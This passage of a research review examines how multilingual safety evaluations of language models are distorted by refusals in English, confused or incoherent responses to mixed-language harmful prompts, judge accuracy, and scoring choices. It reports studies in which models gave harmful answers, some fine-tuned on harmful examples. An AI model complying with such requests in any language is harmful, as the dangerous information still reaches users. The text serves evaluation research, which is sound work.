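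Mixing languages can also be useful. When Li and colleagues prevented QwQ from switching out of Chinese, its accuracy on these problems fell by 5.6 percentage points, although it rose on a set of Chinese exam questions. In safety studies, researchers should label the language of the reasoning and the final answer separately, because a model could reason in English and then refuse in Hindi.

### Refusals in English

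In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested seven open models on harmful prompts in 12 European languages. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had the lowest average unsafe-response rate, about 1%. It also replied to nearly every prompt with the same English sentence, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Only 0.95% of its responses to German prompts were in German. Across the 11 languages other than English, an average of 9.6% of its responses were in the prompt's language. The Llama and Qwen models mostly replied in the prompt's language.

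A model that refuses a German prompt in English still withholds the dangerous information, but someone who doesn't read English may not understand the refusal. English refusals can also badly distort a comparison that labels each conversation by the language of its response. At gpt-oss-20b's rates, only about 95 of every 10,000 German prompts would be labelled German. The model responded unsafely to about 75 of every 10,000. If all 75 unsafe responses were in German, the measured unsafe-response rate for German would be 79% instead of 0.75%. This is the extreme case, and the paper does not report which language the unsafe responses were in.

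Safety training can change the language of a model's responses. Krasnodębska and colleagues took a version of Llama 3.1 8B from which other developers had removed the tendency to refuse, and trained it to prefer refusals using only English examples. Its average unsafe-response rate fell from 59% to 2.5%, but the share of its responses to Slovak prompts that were in Slovak fell from 74% to 23%, and the equivalent share for German fell from 88% to 45%. When the training used equal numbers of examples in all 12 languages, the average share of responses in the prompt's language still fell, from 91% to 68%. The larger Llama 3.1 70B mostly responded in the prompt's language after the same kinds of training.

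For closely related languages, some of these apparent switches could be label errors. One published Slovak refusal from the training data begins "Omlouvám sa", which combines a Czech verb with a Slovak pronoun. The person who reviewed 100 examples in each language read English machine translations, which would hide this mixture.

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) lists the words that typically open each model's refusals. For Yoruba prompts, Qwen 2.5 7B's refusals typically open with "Mo", Yoruba for "I", and Llama 3.1 8B's with the English "I", which suggests that Llama often refused in English.

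### Confused responses to mixed prompts

*Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, a 2026 Cohere Labs blog report, describes how volunteers in Cohere's research community tested Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model, on harmful prompts that mixed English with Hindi or Romanian. Many of the responses were neither refusals nor harmful answers. The volunteers generated the prompts from recent news in seven categories of harm, such as cybercrime and hate speech. Native and near-native speakers checked the results.

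A language model then judged the responses. Besides the usual categories, it could use the label "confused" for responses that were in the wrong language, treated the prompt as a translation task or were incoherent. About 30% of the original model's responses were confused and 66% were genuine refusals. A test with only two categories, safe and unsafe, would have counted both groups as safe and given the model a score of 96%.

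The volunteers also fine-tuned the model on harmful examples. In the versions fine-tuned in English, 44% to 45% of responses were confused. The volunteers suggest that confused responses will become either refusals or harmful answers as models get better at understanding mixed prompts. For the original model, the share of harmful responses could then be from 4% to 34%.

These figures are preliminary. The blog report doesn't give the number of prompts, name the judge or report how often the judge agreed with people. It also doesn't break down the confused category, so the 30% is not a rate of wrong-language responses. It doesn't explain which language counts as wrong when the prompt is half English and half Hindi. A reply in either language, or in Hinglish, could be reasonable.

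A larger study found a similar problem with prompts in a single language. The experiment with web pages used an automatic audit to sort answers that the judge had marked as not harmful. When the four small open models had to answer in Chinese or Hindi, only 40.0% of these answers were genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, the model gave an unusable answer or declined because of difficulty with the language. For Igbo and Swahili together, 17.9% were genuine refusals and 79.2% fell into the second group.

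Some answers labelled unusable in the audit were merely vague, and a vague answer may be a way of declining to help. If vague answers don't count as failures, the 51.5% falls to 34.5% and the 79.2% to 62.5%. Nobody checked the audit's labels by hand. In every language, most of the harmless answers from the six larger or commercial models were refusals.

### Can judges read mixed responses?

There is little direct evidence on whether automatic judges misread mixed-language responses. The available checks mostly compare whole languages. In the web-page study, one native speaker per language rated 400 responses on the same five-point scale as the judge, GPT-4o. The human and GPT-4o ratings matched exactly on 85% of responses in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi. There are no separate figures for mixed responses, so it is unclear whether mixing makes a judge less accurate.

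In the same study, GPT-4o also scored English translations of the answers written in the page's language. The harmful share was 56.3%, close to the 57.4% for the originals and above the 50.3% for answers written in English. The judge's difficulty with other languages therefore explains little of the difference between the originals and the English answers.

Translation can also be part of the normal scoring procedure. To evaluate its model in *Command A* (2025), Cohere translated responses into English before judging them for some languages, using whichever of the translated or original text worked better on a development set. But translation can hide a switch of language, so researchers who use it should label the language of the original response first.

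A judge's errors may also depend on content that changes with the language. In the ten-language joint exercise, where many responses mixed languages, Vij and colleagues describe a ballad about a gunslinger who defends a town with illegal ammunition. The judge marked a Farsi version, whose hero is called Perto, unacceptable for endorsing illegal weapons, but treated the English version, whose hero is called Caleb, differently.

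To test whether mixing languages itself affects a judge, researchers could take responses that speakers have already rated, translate some of the words without changing the meaning, and have the judge score both versions. Requiring a fixed reply, as *IndicJR* did, makes the outcome easier to interpret but leaves little natural text for measuring language.

### Scoring harmless answers that failed

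Researchers can count a harmless answer in the wrong language as safe, count it as a failure or exclude it, just as they can with gibberish in the ten-language exercise. The choice can reverse a comparison between languages, as it does with the unusable answers in the web-page study. The four small models gave harmful answers to 64.3% of the English requests for which they fetched the page, and to an average of 52.7% in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. An estimated 8.2% of responses were unusable in English, compared with 22.0% in the other four languages. The table shows the approximate effect of each choice.

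| Treatment of unusable answers | English | Four other languages | English minus the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as safe | 64.3% harmful | 52.7% harmful | +11.6 points |
| Excluded | 70.0% harmful | 67.6% harmful | +2.4 points |
| Counted as failures | 72.5% harmful or unusable | 74.7% harmful or unusable | −2.2 points |

The share of refusals was about 25% in both groups, so the models were no more cautious outside English. The main difference was that they produced usable answers less often.

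Counting these answers as safe makes sense if the aim is to measure how much dangerous information a model gives out. But the result may not hold for a later model, which could comply just as often and be better at the language. Counting them as failures suits a test of whether people get a proper response in their own language. The resulting rate should not be called an unsafe-response rate, because it includes harmless responses.

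Excluding individual responses leaves a different set of prompts in each language. If a model can handle simple requests in Swahili but not complicated ones, the remaining Swahili results will cover only the simple requests, while the English results still cover both. Researchers can avoid this by excluding a prompt from all languages when it fails in one, although the results then apply only to requests the model can handle in every language.

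*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* dropped its whole category of copyright prompts in every language, which kept the remaining requests matched across languages. The model could reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, so these prompts measured its ability to write in each language.

Researchers should treat an English refusal to a Hindi prompt differently from incoherent text, because it is a real refusal as well as a failure to use the person's language. If they record the outcome and the language separately, they can count the response as a refusal in a safety comparison and as an error in a test of language use. They should always count harmful responses in the wrong language as harmful, because dangerous instructions in English remain dangerous after a Hindi prompt, particularly if the person can read English or translate them.
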